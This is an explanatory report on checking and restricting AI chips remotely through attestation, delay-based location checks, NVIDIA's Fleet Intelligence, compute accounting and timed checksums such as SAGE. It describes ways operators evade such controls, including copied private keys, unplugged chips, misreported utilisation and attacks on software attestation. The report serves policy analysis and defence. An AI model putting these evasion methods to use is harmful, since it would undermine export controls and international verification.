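# Software-only enforcement over AI hardware: what can be done without access to the chips

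## The chips, the parties and the kinds of access

Software-only enforcement over AI hardware means checking and restricting AI chips using only messages, code, updates and digital permissions, without anyone visiting the chips. AI chips are specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Researchers have most closely studied NVIDIA's H100, which belongs to the Hopper generation; the company's later generations are Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A government, chip maker or treaty body may come to rely on software-only enforcement when it has to enforce rules on chips in a building its staff cannot enter.

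Suppose a government learns that a company abroad is using 10,000 AI chips for a training run that an international agreement prohibits. At eight chips per server, the run uses 1,250 servers, perhaps in a single building. The project is large, but well short of the largest. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as typical for frontier developers. The host country turns inspectors away, so the government can act on the chips only by sending them a message or withholding one they need.

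The government now has three tasks. It has to detect the violation, which here means getting from a tip to evidence about which chips are doing what. It has to deny further use, so that the run does not continue, and it has to confirm that use has stopped. Confirmation is separate from denial because a chip that stops responding may have shut down, or the operator may have unplugged the network cable and kept computing, and the two look the same from outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into similar categories: monitoring, verification and enforcement. Its verification category covers proof of any claim about how someone uses chips. This includes the claim that use has stopped, which is hard to verify because it comes from an operator who has already broken the rules.

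### Why chips are a point of control

Anyone with a copy of a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can make another at almost no cost. Chips can't be copied this way, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing AI through hardware on that difference. Outsiders can detect large-scale training because it takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, and regulators can count them and measure their computing power. Very few firms can make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. As of 2023, high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, a figure that O'Gara and colleagues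 cite to argue that rules for them need hardly affect anything else.

All this supports control at the point of sale, but smugglers can get around it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), described smuggling as already under way and likely to grow. Prosecutors have since brought criminal cases against groups accused of trying to smuggle large volumes of NVIDIA chips, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, and US lawmakers have looked for technical fixes. Smuggled chips also weaken the argument from counting because they are undeclared. The verifier does not know where they are, may not know that they exist, and has no address to send a message to.

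Physical inspection is the obvious alternative to remote control. Ansari rates it as deployable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. It also needs consent, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects some states to see verification as too intrusive in their domestic affairs and as a risk to secrets such as the location and size of their computing capacity. Remote control would avoid the travel and some of these objections, but it is uncertain whether it would work. Expert estimates in the Board's brief for hardware-based verification between states range from an optimistic two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Sastry and colleagues listed remote enforcement through hardware as an option, but noted that they disagreed about which of the listed options were desirable.

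### The four parties

The operator is whoever physically holds and runs the chips, which in the example is the company. The company has physical custody, meaning it controls the building, racks, power and cabling and has the right to remove chips. It also has administrator rights over every program on the servers.

The remote verifier, here the foreign government, can only exchange messages with the chips. It may hold a cryptographic key for signing permissions, but the chips will recognise those permissions only if someone built in that ability beforehand.

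The chip maker designs the hardware, sets the secret keys inside it and holds the private key that signs its firmware, the low-level code that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. A verifier can therefore do very little without the maker's help. The verifier and the maker can be separate parties, and Petrie (2024) argues in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that they should be, because a maker that also decides who may use its chips has a conflict of interest, since every refusal is bad publicity.

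The host state decides who crosses the border and enters the building, and it has authority over the electricity supply and the network links. It can order a shutdown that no message from abroad could achieve. It can also protect the operator, or be the operator itself. It can act against remote controls before any dispute arises. For example, heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China accused NVIDIA of building kill switches and tracking functions into its accelerators, which NVIDIA denied.

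### The layers of an AI server

A control over a chip has to sit somewhere in the machine, and the place decides who can take it out again.

| Layer, from the top down | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Runs the training code and any monitoring programs | The operator, freely |
| Driver | Passes work from the operating system to the chip | The operator, who can replace or modify it |
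| Firmware | Starts the chip and manages its basic functions | The maker writes and signs it; the operator can load any signed version that the chip still accepts |
| Root of trust | Holds the chip's secret keys and checks which firmware may run | The maker, at manufacture; afterwards only someone who attacks the hardware |
| Circuit | Does the arithmetic and moves the data | The designer and the factory; afterwards only someone who edits the silicon |
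| Enclosure | Protects the chip and its board, in some designs with tamper sensors | The maker at assembly; the operator with tools |
| Power | Keeps everything above it running | The operator and the host state |
| Network | Joins the chips to each other and to the outside | The operator inside the building; carriers and the host state beyond it |

For a remote verifier, the most important distinction is between the driver, which the operator controls, and the firmware, which the operator can't alter. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces how an H100 starts up in confidential-computing mode, which keeps a cloud customer's data secret from whoever runs the machine. The driver sends several firmware images to the chip. A small security processor on the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on each image before launching the code on a second processor, which manages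 the rest of the chip. NVIDIA also burns an identity key into fuses during manufacture, and only one security engine on the chip can read it. The chip can use keys derived from such an identity to produce an attestation, a signed statement of what it is and which code it has loaded.

Much of this description is inferred, because NVIDIA publishes few specifications. Gu and colleagues pieced the system together from intercepted traffic, patents and talks. These sources sometimes conflict, and a talk and the patents differ on which engine handles attestation. An outside verifier would have to trust NVIDIA about much of the system.

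Confidential computing was not meant for enforcement. Its designers aim to keep data secret and unaltered even if an attacker controls the host machine, rewrites the chip's start-up memory or pulls the chip out of its slot. They do not promise availability, and Gu and colleagues note that whoever controls the host can cut off service at will. This is an inconvenience for a cloud customer, but it means a remote verifier cannot be sure that any message, in either direction, will get through.

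### Three things called software control

People use "software control" to mean at least three arrangements that have little in common except that nobody has to visit the chips.

The weakest kind of access is a program that the operator can remove. Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service from NVIDIA, is a current example. The customer installs a small agent on each server, and the agent streams data on power, temperature, use and errors to NVIDIA's cloud. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not on Hopper chips such as the H100, it also collects signed measurements that let NVIDIA check daily that the chip is genuine and its firmware has not been tampered with. The agent's code is open to inspection. The agent changes nothing on the host, so it cannot slow or stop a chip, and an operator with something to hide would uninstall it. A limit in the driver would be little stronger. Blackwell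 and later chips work only with the open version of the driver's kernel modules, according to NVIDIA's driver documentation, and an operator with the source code can delete a check and rebuild the module.

Firmware protected by the root of trust is harder to remove. Petrie's 2024 design uses such firmware to enforce an offline licence, a signed permission for a limited amount of use, without which the chip stops. The chip must reject unsigned firmware, have a counter that only goes up to prevent a return to older versions, and have memory that the operator cannot easily rewrite. Public documentation suggests that the H100 meets all three requirements, though Petrie could not tell how much of the protected memory is free. In the best case, an update could bring the design to chips already in use within a year, but someone has to install it. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests legal compulsion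 where a government can apply it, and otherwise inducements such as the warranty or easier approval for future purchases. The operator in the example has probably given up on all such inducements. Firmware control can therefore be used remotely only if it was in place before the quarrel began, and even then the design has no added defence against someone who attacks the hardware itself.

Purpose-built locking circuits would be the hardest for a chip's operator to defeat. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across each chip, each controlling a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing. A block works only while it has a valid permission. Each block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Instead of finding a single flaw, an attacker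 would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Ansari is less sure of the figures and thinks 40,000 transistors may be barely enough once a designer adds protection against eavesdropping on power use and against induced faults. Nobody has built such a chip at scale, and the circuits cannot be added to existing chips.

Software-only enforcement can include locking circuits, even though they are hardware, because the term refers only to what the verifier does at the moment of enforcement, which is to send or withhold a message. Most of the difference in strength between methods comes from what the maker built into the chips years earlier, which the term doesn't specify.

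In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, accepts optional software under the user's control but rejects any hard-wired switch as a permanent flaw, and states that its chips contain none. NVIDIA is therefore willing to supply only the kind of control that an uncooperative operator can switch off immediately.

### Who might resist

Most chip security protects the user from outsiders. In enforcement, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, the user may be the attacker and has physical access to the chip. CNAS notes that commercial versions of these security features are generally not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with that access. How much this matters depends on who the attacker is.

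A smuggler moves chips past export controls to sell them, and is unlikely to run a semiconductor laboratory. The attacks open to a smuggler are mostly logical ones, which exploit weak firmware checks or flaws in the code that validates permissions. Smugglers roughly match Ansari's lowest tier of adversary, and Ansari thinks existing techniques can in principle deal with these attacks. Even an imperfect lock would remove much of the reason for smuggling if it stopped the chips from working for the buyer.

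A well-funded company can go further. Petrie's 2025 design is mainly meant to stop a secret, non-state project with a billion dollars and hardware expertise from unlocking 10,000 or more chips unnoticed. That budget allows at most $100,000 per chip, including the purchase price. Such a group could disturb a chip's supply voltage to make it skip a check, or read secrets from its power use. Ansari expects it to do this selectively rather than on an industrial scale.

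A state can open a chip's package, probe the wiring and edit individual circuits with an ion beam. Ansari judges this implausible across thousands of chips, even for a state, and worries more about a backdoor that someone inserts during design or manufacturing, because it would spread through a whole production run. That judgement seems right for attacks that need new laboratory work on every chip, but it is less reassuring if the laboratory finds a flaw that technicians can then exploit on the rest with little effort.

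CNAS also sorts settings by how much the attacker minds being caught: some attackers will hardly risk it, some will spend heavily but want to stay hidden, and some do not care. A state that has left an agreement belongs in the last group, whatever its budget. This is a problem for the standard Ansari recommends against states, that tampering should leave traces for someone to find later, as in nuclear inspections. CNAS likewise considers visible traces of tampering a sufficient safeguard where occasional physical inspections are possible. In the example, inspections are not possible, so only the operator would see a broken seal.

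## Checking a chip's identity, location and use from a distance

A government that cannot inspect a building can still send messages to the chips inside and study the replies. A well-designed exchange can establish which chip replied, which firmware it had loaded and roughly how far away it was. The government learns much less about how the operator is using the chip, and it learns nothing from an unplugged chip.

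### Attestation, step by step

Attestation works with a pair of keys. The private key stays inside the chip and signs messages. Anyone who has the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The verifier picks a long random number and sends it to the chip as a challenge. Nobody could have predicted the number, so the operator cannot record a good reply one day and play it back the next.
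2. The chip collects measurements of the code it has loaded. A measurement is a short string of digits computed from a piece of firmware, and any change to the firmware, however small, produces a different string.
3. The chip signs the random number and the measurements together. Because one signature covers both, the operator cannot attach last year's clean measurements to today's number.
4. The verifier checks the signature against a certificate, which is the maker's own signed statement that this public key belongs to a genuine chip. It then compares the measurements with the values that the maker expects for approved firmware.

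In the version NVIDIA describes, software on the server sends the signed measurements to the company's Remote Attestation Service. The service compares them with a manifest of expected values, which NVIDIA generates for each new version of the chip's start-up firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. A foreign government that did not want to depend on NVIDIA's verdict could use Intel's attestation service, which covers the H100 and the newer B200, but the certificates would still trace back to NVIDIA.

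Suppose the company with 10,000 chips lets all of them reply, and every reply passes. The government has then seen 10,000 different keys. As long as nobody has copied a key, at least 10,000 genuine chips are switched on, reachable and loaded with firmware that NVIDIA approved. The company may be keeping other chips off the network.

The chips would send the same replies whether they were doing the prohibited training run or a weather forecast. NVIDIA's manifests cover NVIDIA's own firmware, and a customer can run almost any program on top of it. Confidential computing can extend the measurements to the customer's program. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using this to let two countries evaluate each other's AI models. The chips would run only code that both sides had approved, and neither side would see the other's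 secrets. But the operator has to agree to run an approved program, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

A passing reply also applies only to the moment of the check. Even with Fleet Intelligence's daily checks, the operator decides what happens between them. The exchange is also reliable only if the private key exists nowhere outside the chip. That is not a safe assumption for all hardware, since researchers have published ways to defeat attestation on some of it.

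### Measuring distance by delay

Attestation does not reveal where a chip is. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists satellite positioning, timed messages and geofencing as the main approaches. Geofencing limits what a chip does outside a set area, so it needs another method to find the chip's location. Satellite positioning is precise, but the operator controls the building and can feed a receiver false signals. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Brass and Aarne (2024) therefore favour timed messages. They consider these much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake, and still precise enough for export controls.

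A delay-based location check uses trusted "landmark" servers at known places. A landmark server sends the chip a fresh random challenge, the chip signs and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip takes 12 ms, the signal spent at most 6 ms travelling each way, and the chip is within about 1,200 km of the server.

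If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply within 12 ms from a chip that its owner has registered in Malaysia, the chip cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, almost 2,000 km from Singapore. This holds even on the more cautious assumption that the signal travels at nearly 300 km per millisecond, as it does over radio links and hollow-core fibre. The chip could then be at most 1,800 km from Singapore.

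The operator can add delay but cannot remove it. Holding back each reply for 50 ms adds 5,000 km to the radius, so the verifier knows only that the chip is somewhere in a circle covering much of Asia. Network congestion has the same effect, even when the operator is honest. The check can therefore show that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far from one. According to Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, officials can rule out that the chip is further away than its buyer claims.

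An enforcement rule has to take account of this, because an honest operator can prove that a chip is in Malaysia with a quick reply, but can prove that it is not in China only by showing that it is close to somewhere else. Slow replies prove nothing either way. Proof is harder near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese frontier, so a chip in a data centre there would have to reply to a server in the same city within 1.4 ms to show that it is outside China. The chip's signing time counts as travel time, and every millisecond of it adds 100 km to the radius within which the chip could be. Signing alone could take up the full 1.4 ms, and placing more servers nearby would not shorten it.

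Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an operator might shorten the delay by using private fibre and fast connections. This can remove only the delay above the physical minimum. Ordinary internet traffic takes detours and waits in routers, so a typical round trip over 1,200 km takes longer than the 12 ms a signal needs in fibre. If the verifier draws its circles from typical round trips, an operator with a direct private line can reply faster and appear closer than it is. The verifier can prevent this by using the physical speed of the signal, since no private line can make the reply arrive sooner than that speed allows, but the circles will be larger.

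A copied private key defeats the check completely. Suppose the operator extracts the key from a chip, loads it onto an ordinary server in Malaysia and ships the chip to China. The server receives the challenge, signs it correctly and replies in a few milliseconds. The calculations about signal speed are still right, but they now locate the key rather than the chip. Forwarding the challenge from Malaysia to the chip in China would fail, because the extra distance would add a detectable delay. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart call protection of the private key the main security issue for this kind of check.

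In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their physical characteristics, which, unlike a cryptographic key, an attacker cannot copy. Their proof of concept re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. This is encouraging, but an enforcement scheme would need to tell apart many thousands of chips of the same model, even when some operators try to imitate a chip they have moved.

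Avellar and Grunewald point out two further gaps. Someone who takes over a landmark server can falsify the measurements directly. The check also works only on chips that an operator has installed, powered and connected, so a chip that goes missing from a ship or a warehouse is never checked.

### How far to rely on the location check

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods that regulators could put into practice within about a year. They rate the delay-based check "Novel" for maturity, "High" for effectiveness and "Not Invasive" for the access it requires. Of the six location methods they compare, the only others rated "High" for effectiveness are on-site inspections and requests to send back randomly chosen chips, both of which involve handling the hardware.

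The ratings seem somewhat generous. "High" means that a method is difficult to evade for every adversary the two researchers consider, including well-resourced state-linked groups, which are the most likely to extract a key. "Not Invasive" is supposed to describe methods that rely on public or already reported information, but this one needs new firmware on the chip and a connection to it from outside. The ratings are, as the researchers make clear, their own judgement rather than the result of tests. "High" looks fair for brokers and shell companies, but for a state it is accurate only as long as the keys stay secret.

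Cost is a stronger point in its favour. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers, which is little compared with a major chip maker's profits. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that having chips signal their location was the cheapest option, according to Infobae, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. The alternatives under a proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, are site inspections and sworn statements from companies. MIT Technology Review also considered location signalling the hardest of the three to evade. It is probably harder to evade than a sworn statement, but ranking it above inspections is more doubtful, since an inspector who tests a chip in person does not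 have to trust a reply over a network.

The industry disputes that the method is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately assured him that the company could comply. Infobae reports that NVIDIA has not confirmed this. Avellar and Grunewald note that developers have already demonstrated a rudimentary version of the method on H100 chips. The basic measurement evidently works, but the demonstration doesn't show how well the method would work when operators want it to fail.

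Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects to any location tracking. He argues that operators can route location messages through intermediaries or disable them, that a tracking system would give attackers a map of sensitive sites, and that law-abiding companies would bear the costs and false alarms while smugglers carried on. The point about intermediaries is weak against a delay-based check, because a detour adds delay and makes a chip look further away, while the operator has to prove that it is near. Such a check also gives away less than a satellite fix, and Scher and Thiergart list as an advantage that it may reveal only a chip's general location. But Hoefer is right that an operator can disable the messages, and right to worry about false alarms.

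### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Fleet Intelligence combines several of these checks in one commercial service. It displays the data from its agents by "compute zone", a group of servers that the customer has enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. It does not offer attestation for Hopper chips, although the chips support it, since Intel's service covers the H100.

It is less clear how Fleet Intelligence establishes location. TRT World reported in December 2025, citing an NVIDIA official, that the software would estimate a chip's position from delays in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA's technical introduction to the released service describes compute zones and does not mention delays. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that when NVIDIA made the tool compulsory for some customers in November 2026, it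 did not specify which method the audits would use to check location.

If the location is only the zone in which a customer enrolled a server, an auditor should treat it as the operator's own declaration. A timed and signed reply is better evidence, but only if the landmark server does the timing, because the operator controls the machine the agent runs on and could alter the agent to report any delay. On Hopper chips, the service also has no signed identity to attach to the measurement.

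NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip NVIDIA sells) by 30 November 2026, according to company figures reported in CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is many for a new service, but a small share of the world's stock. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, co-host Aqib Zakaria puts the US total at upwards of 30 million H100-equivalents, a unit that converts different chips into H100s by computing power. Even if every GPU in the service were as powerful as five H100s, they would total about half a million H100-equivalents, less than 2% of the US figure.

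Only a narrow group of companies has to install the tool. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol if they wanted to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners, which brings preferred access to chips. Participation was otherwise voluntary, and NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would also require the tool at "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States, as The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports. CBS News describes the requirement as covering only some neoclouds. The neoclouds covered will use the tool to show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where.

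*Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, from TechRadar, reports that NVIDIA has disclosed no penalty for a provider that refuses, but the company can presumably withhold future chips. That gives it some leverage over providers that want to keep buying, but none over buyers who got their chips through smugglers and never expected to deal with NVIDIA again. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought the service was unlikely to work against smuggling as long as operators could decline it. The new requirement addresses this problem only for the companies it covers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Few of their operators are likely to have enrolled these chips in the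 service.

The service may still help to find chips that go missing from a legitimate buyer. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang told the US Senate in December 2026 that the service would help to detect and prevent smuggling, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Detection is plausible if someone compares the enrolled chips with sales records and investigates any discrepancies. The company also plans to supplement the software with visits to customers' sites after delivery.

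### Why use is harder to check than identity

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip or for what. Hoefer notes that a GPU in Singapore might serve a US company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. In the ChinaTalk interview, Zakaria estimates that China can already remotely access almost a million H100-equivalents in data centres in Southeast Asia. These chips could pass every identity and location check without anyone giving false information.

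A chip's identity is easy to check because the maker puts a secret in each chip and knows in advance what a correct reply looks like. Its use is harder to check because a workload contains no such secret. Training a model and serving it to customers both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the verifier has no reference value for "a prohibited training run" to compare with. The verifier has to infer the use from side effects such as power draw, memory traffic and messages between chips, but the operator chooses the program and can change it until those side effects look like those of a permitted use.

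Scher and Thiergart think classifying workloads from outside signals such as power consumption is likely to be difficult against a state. They are more hopeful if the state grants temporary access to its code, because the verifier could then record the signals that known workloads produce on those particular machines. An operator that has turned inspectors away is unlikely to grant that access.

A verifier can add up computing work instead of classifying it. To calculate the total for a cloud provider's customer, Avellar and Grunewald multiply a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of seconds and the number of chips. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training, so 10,000 of them running for 30 days at 40% of peak speed perform about 10^25 operations. The total shows whether a customer had enough computing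 power for a large training run, but not whether one took place, because serving a popular model for a month could use the same amount.

The inputs also come from the provider's own records. A provider that reports 20% utilisation instead of 40% halves the total, and one that splits a customer's work among several accounts makes each account look small. A customer can get the same result by using several providers, which is why Avellar and Grunewald want providers to share information. They rate these audits "Medium" for effectiveness, but rate checks on whether a customer's declared use fits its line of business only "Low", because a front company can be set up to fit.

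Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter kind of accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips have done and then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. The 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can confirm 90% of the register, 720,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, equivalent to 1,000 chips running continuously all month. Whether that is acceptable depends on how small a training run the agreement prohibits. It also depends on how many other data centres have a similar number of unexplained chip-hours, since developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

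To confirm an entry in the register, the verifier would re-run part of the declared work and compare the results. Both sides would need a data centre that they trusted not to leak the operator's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. Their most promising alternative is to give each group of, say, 128 chips fast links within the group but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry the text that a model reads and writes when serving customers, but not the much larger volume of data that groups of chips must exchange to train a model together. The verifier would not need to see any code, but it would need physical access to install the limit and to make sure that nobody added another cable.

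The better methods of checking how chips are used require the operator's records, its code or access to its building. A verifier facing an uncooperative operator can expect to learn from messages alone that certain chips exist and are running approved firmware, and perhaps that they are within some distance of a server. Evidence of a prohibited training run would have to come from elsewhere, such as a whistleblower.

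### When a chip does not reply

All of these checks need a reply, and an operator can prevent one by unplugging a cable. A missing reply doesn't prove that the operator is hiding something, because honest operators also switch chips off for repairs, move them, keep spares and have network failures.

In an illustrative scheme covering 100,000 chips, smugglers have diverted 200, all of which are silent. Another 1,996 chips, 2% of the rest, are offline for ordinary reasons on any given day. The verifier therefore sees about 2,200 silent chips, only 9% of them diverted. If it punished the owner of every silent chip, it would penalize the owners of about ten legitimate chips for every diverted one.

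The figure is so low because diversion is rare in the example. If smugglers had taken 5,000 chips, more than 70% of the silent ones would be diverted. But a verifier does not know the diversion rate beforehand, and the scheme is partly meant to measure it.

Waiting helps, because most chips that are offline for ordinary reasons come back. If nine in ten of them reply within a month, about 200 legitimate chips remain silent alongside the 200 diverted ones, so diverted chips make up half of the silent chips. But some legitimate chips never come back. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, roughly 450 of the 99,800 chips would fail for good within a year, more than twice the number diverted. The rate is based on only a handful of failures at a single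 site, so it may be well off for other data centres. Still, chips fail often enough that a smuggler could plausibly claim a missing chip broke and the data centre threw it away. The verifier would need to see the broken chip to test that claim.

Patterns across many chips are more informative than the status of a single chip. A customer with 200 chips would normally have about four offline. If all 200 stop responding on the same day and still don't respond after the local network has recovered, that is much stronger evidence of smuggling than 200 unresponsive chips scattered among hundreds of owners. A careful smuggler would try to avoid this pattern by taking a few chips from each of many sites.

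When a chip stops responding, the first step should therefore be to ask its owner to reconnect it or account for it by a deadline, which takes little effort and is easy to reverse. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar order, with delay-based checks running continuously and video or on-site inspections following when something looks wrong. But owners who never account for their chips must face some consequence. Otherwise, disconnecting becomes the obvious choice for anyone with something to hide, and only honest owners will keep replying.

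By contrast, if all 10,000 chips in the prohibited training run go silent on the afternoon that the host country turns the inspectors away, the government can be fairly confident that someone disconnected them on purpose. It still cannot confirm that the run has stopped.

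## Testing and resetting hardware that cannot be trusted

Key-based attestation fails if the operator has copied the chip's secret key or found a way to alter its firmware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have repeatedly broken the protected modes of ordinary processors, and have broken the H100's confidential-computing mode at low cost.

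A verifier who trusts neither the key nor the firmware can still rely on the chip's physical limits, which are its maximum number of operations per second and its fixed amount of memory. Computer security researchers have designed tests based on these limits since the early 2000s, mostly for cheap devices that have no protected keys. The device has to do a task that needs all its speed or all its memory, so that hidden code would either delay the answer or not fit in memory.

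### Timing a checksum

In timed software attestation, the verifier asks a device to compute a checksum and measures how long the answer takes. A checksum is a short number that depends on everything in the memory it covers. SWATT, which Seshadri and three colleagues published in 2004, does this for embedded devices, the small computers inside sensors and appliances. The verifier sends a random challenge, which the device uses to generate an unpredictable order for reading its memory. The device mixes each value it reads into the checksum. The verifier has a copy of what the memory should contain, so it can compute the correct answer itself.

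Suppose malicious code has overwritten part of the memory. To return the right checksum, the code has to keep a copy of the original contents, check whether each read falls in the altered part, and redirect those that do to the copy. It cannot compute the checksum beforehand because the order of the reads isn't known in advance. If each read normally takes 20 instructions and the extra check adds two, the checksum takes 10% longer, so a ten-second checksum arrives one second late.

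Reading the whole memory becomes too slow on larger machines. *Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) therefore checks only a small program, which computes a checksum of its own code on an Intel Pentium IV Xeon processor. A correct answer that arrives on time shows that this program is intact. The program then measures a larger program, sends the result to the verifier and starts the larger program. *Pioneer* also uses this method to detect rootkits, a type of malware that hides inside the operating system. Its detector found every publicly known rootkit for version 2.6 of the Linux kernel.

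These results depend on several assumptions. The verifier must know the exact processor model, clock speed and memory delay, and nobody can have overclocked the processor or replaced it with a faster one. The checksum program must also be the fastest possible, since an attacker with a faster version could use the time saved to cheat. Seshadri and colleagues called it an open problem to prove that no faster version exists. The device must also be unable to pass the challenge to a faster machine (a "proxy attack"). They suggest preventing this by connecting the device directly to the verifier with a cable, or by configuring the local network so that the device can reach only the verifier.

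A remote verifier can do neither, because the operator controls the cables and the local network. Pioneer also requires the verifier to know that each answer comes from the machine under test, which the direct cable ensures. Over the internet, that assurance usually comes from a signature made with a secret key on the device, but the verifier is using Pioneer because it does not trust that key.

### Attacks on the early schemes

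Timed attestation has had trouble even on small devices in a laboratory. *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues, 2009) presents two general attacks, both carried out on commercially available sensors. One used return-oriented programming, which strings together fragments of code already on the device, so the attacker needs to add little code that a checksum could catch. The other compressed the legitimate code to make room for malicious code. The paper also describes more specific attacks that broke SWATT and a related family of schemes, and argues that these schemes would be hard to fix. Other researchers have contested some of these findings.

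*Conqueror*, by Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi, reports that researchers also defeated Pioneer. They put the processor's record of memory addresses out of sync, so that it could read clean code at an address while running different code. The paper adds that Pioneer does not cover an attacker who controls a hypervisor, the software that runs beneath an operating system. In 2012 El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues concluded that software-only techniques lacked concrete security guarantees. This criticism seems right, because a timing test shows only that an answer arrived faster than the known attacks allow, and someone may later find a faster attack.

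### SAGE, a version for GPUs

A GPU is a better target than a sensor in one respect, because a program can use so much of it that hidden code has almost nowhere to run. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger et al., 2023) describes a checksum program for NVIDIA's A100, the generation before the H100. The program occupies all 108 of the chip's processing units and all of their registers, the chip's fastest storage. Reading from main memory takes 250 to 500 clock cycles, and the program fills the wait with arithmetic so that an attacker cannot use the time. NVIDIA publishes little about the chip's native instructions, so the team had to work out their format and write the critical part by hand. Their version ran about 230% faster than the same code translated by NVIDIA's tools.

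The team tested four versions:

| Version of the checksum | Average time on the A100 | Share of peak speed | Time for an AMD server to compute the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast version | 0.4941 s | 99% | 21.6 s |
| Fast version with one useless instruction added to the loop, simulating an attack | 0.4977 s | 98% | 21.6 s |
| Version that rewrites its own code as it runs | 0.1309 s | 75% | 9.99 s |
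| Self-rewriting version with extra work added to fill the waiting time | 12.40 s | 100% | 497 s |

The verifier rejects any answer that takes longer than 0.4964 seconds. The fastest run with one extra instruction took 0.4966 seconds, 0.2 milliseconds over the limit, so every such run was rejected. About 0.5% of honest runs also exceed the limit. Testing 10,000 chips would produce roughly 50 false alarms per round, most of which a second run would clear up.

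This result is impressive, but it applies to the fast version, which does not rewrite its own code. Self-rewriting is SAGE's protection against an attacker who runs altered code while computing the checksum over a clean copy elsewhere. To make it work on the A100, the team had to lengthen the loop from 428 instructions to 8,342. This reduces one extra instruction's share of the loop to about a twentieth of what it was, and the chip wastes a quarter of its capacity waiting for code to load. The last version uses that idle capacity, but Ivanov and colleagues consider its checking time too long to be practical. The prototype therefore does not offer both the narrow timing margin and the full protection within a practical checking time. The team believes NVIDIA could improve on this with its knowledge of the hardware.

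SAGE can also create a new secret key on a chip without using one from the factory. The chip authenticates the new key with the correct checksum, which for a moment only that chip has. This would help a verifier who suspects that someone has copied the factory keys, but it works only if no other machine can compute the checksum as quickly.

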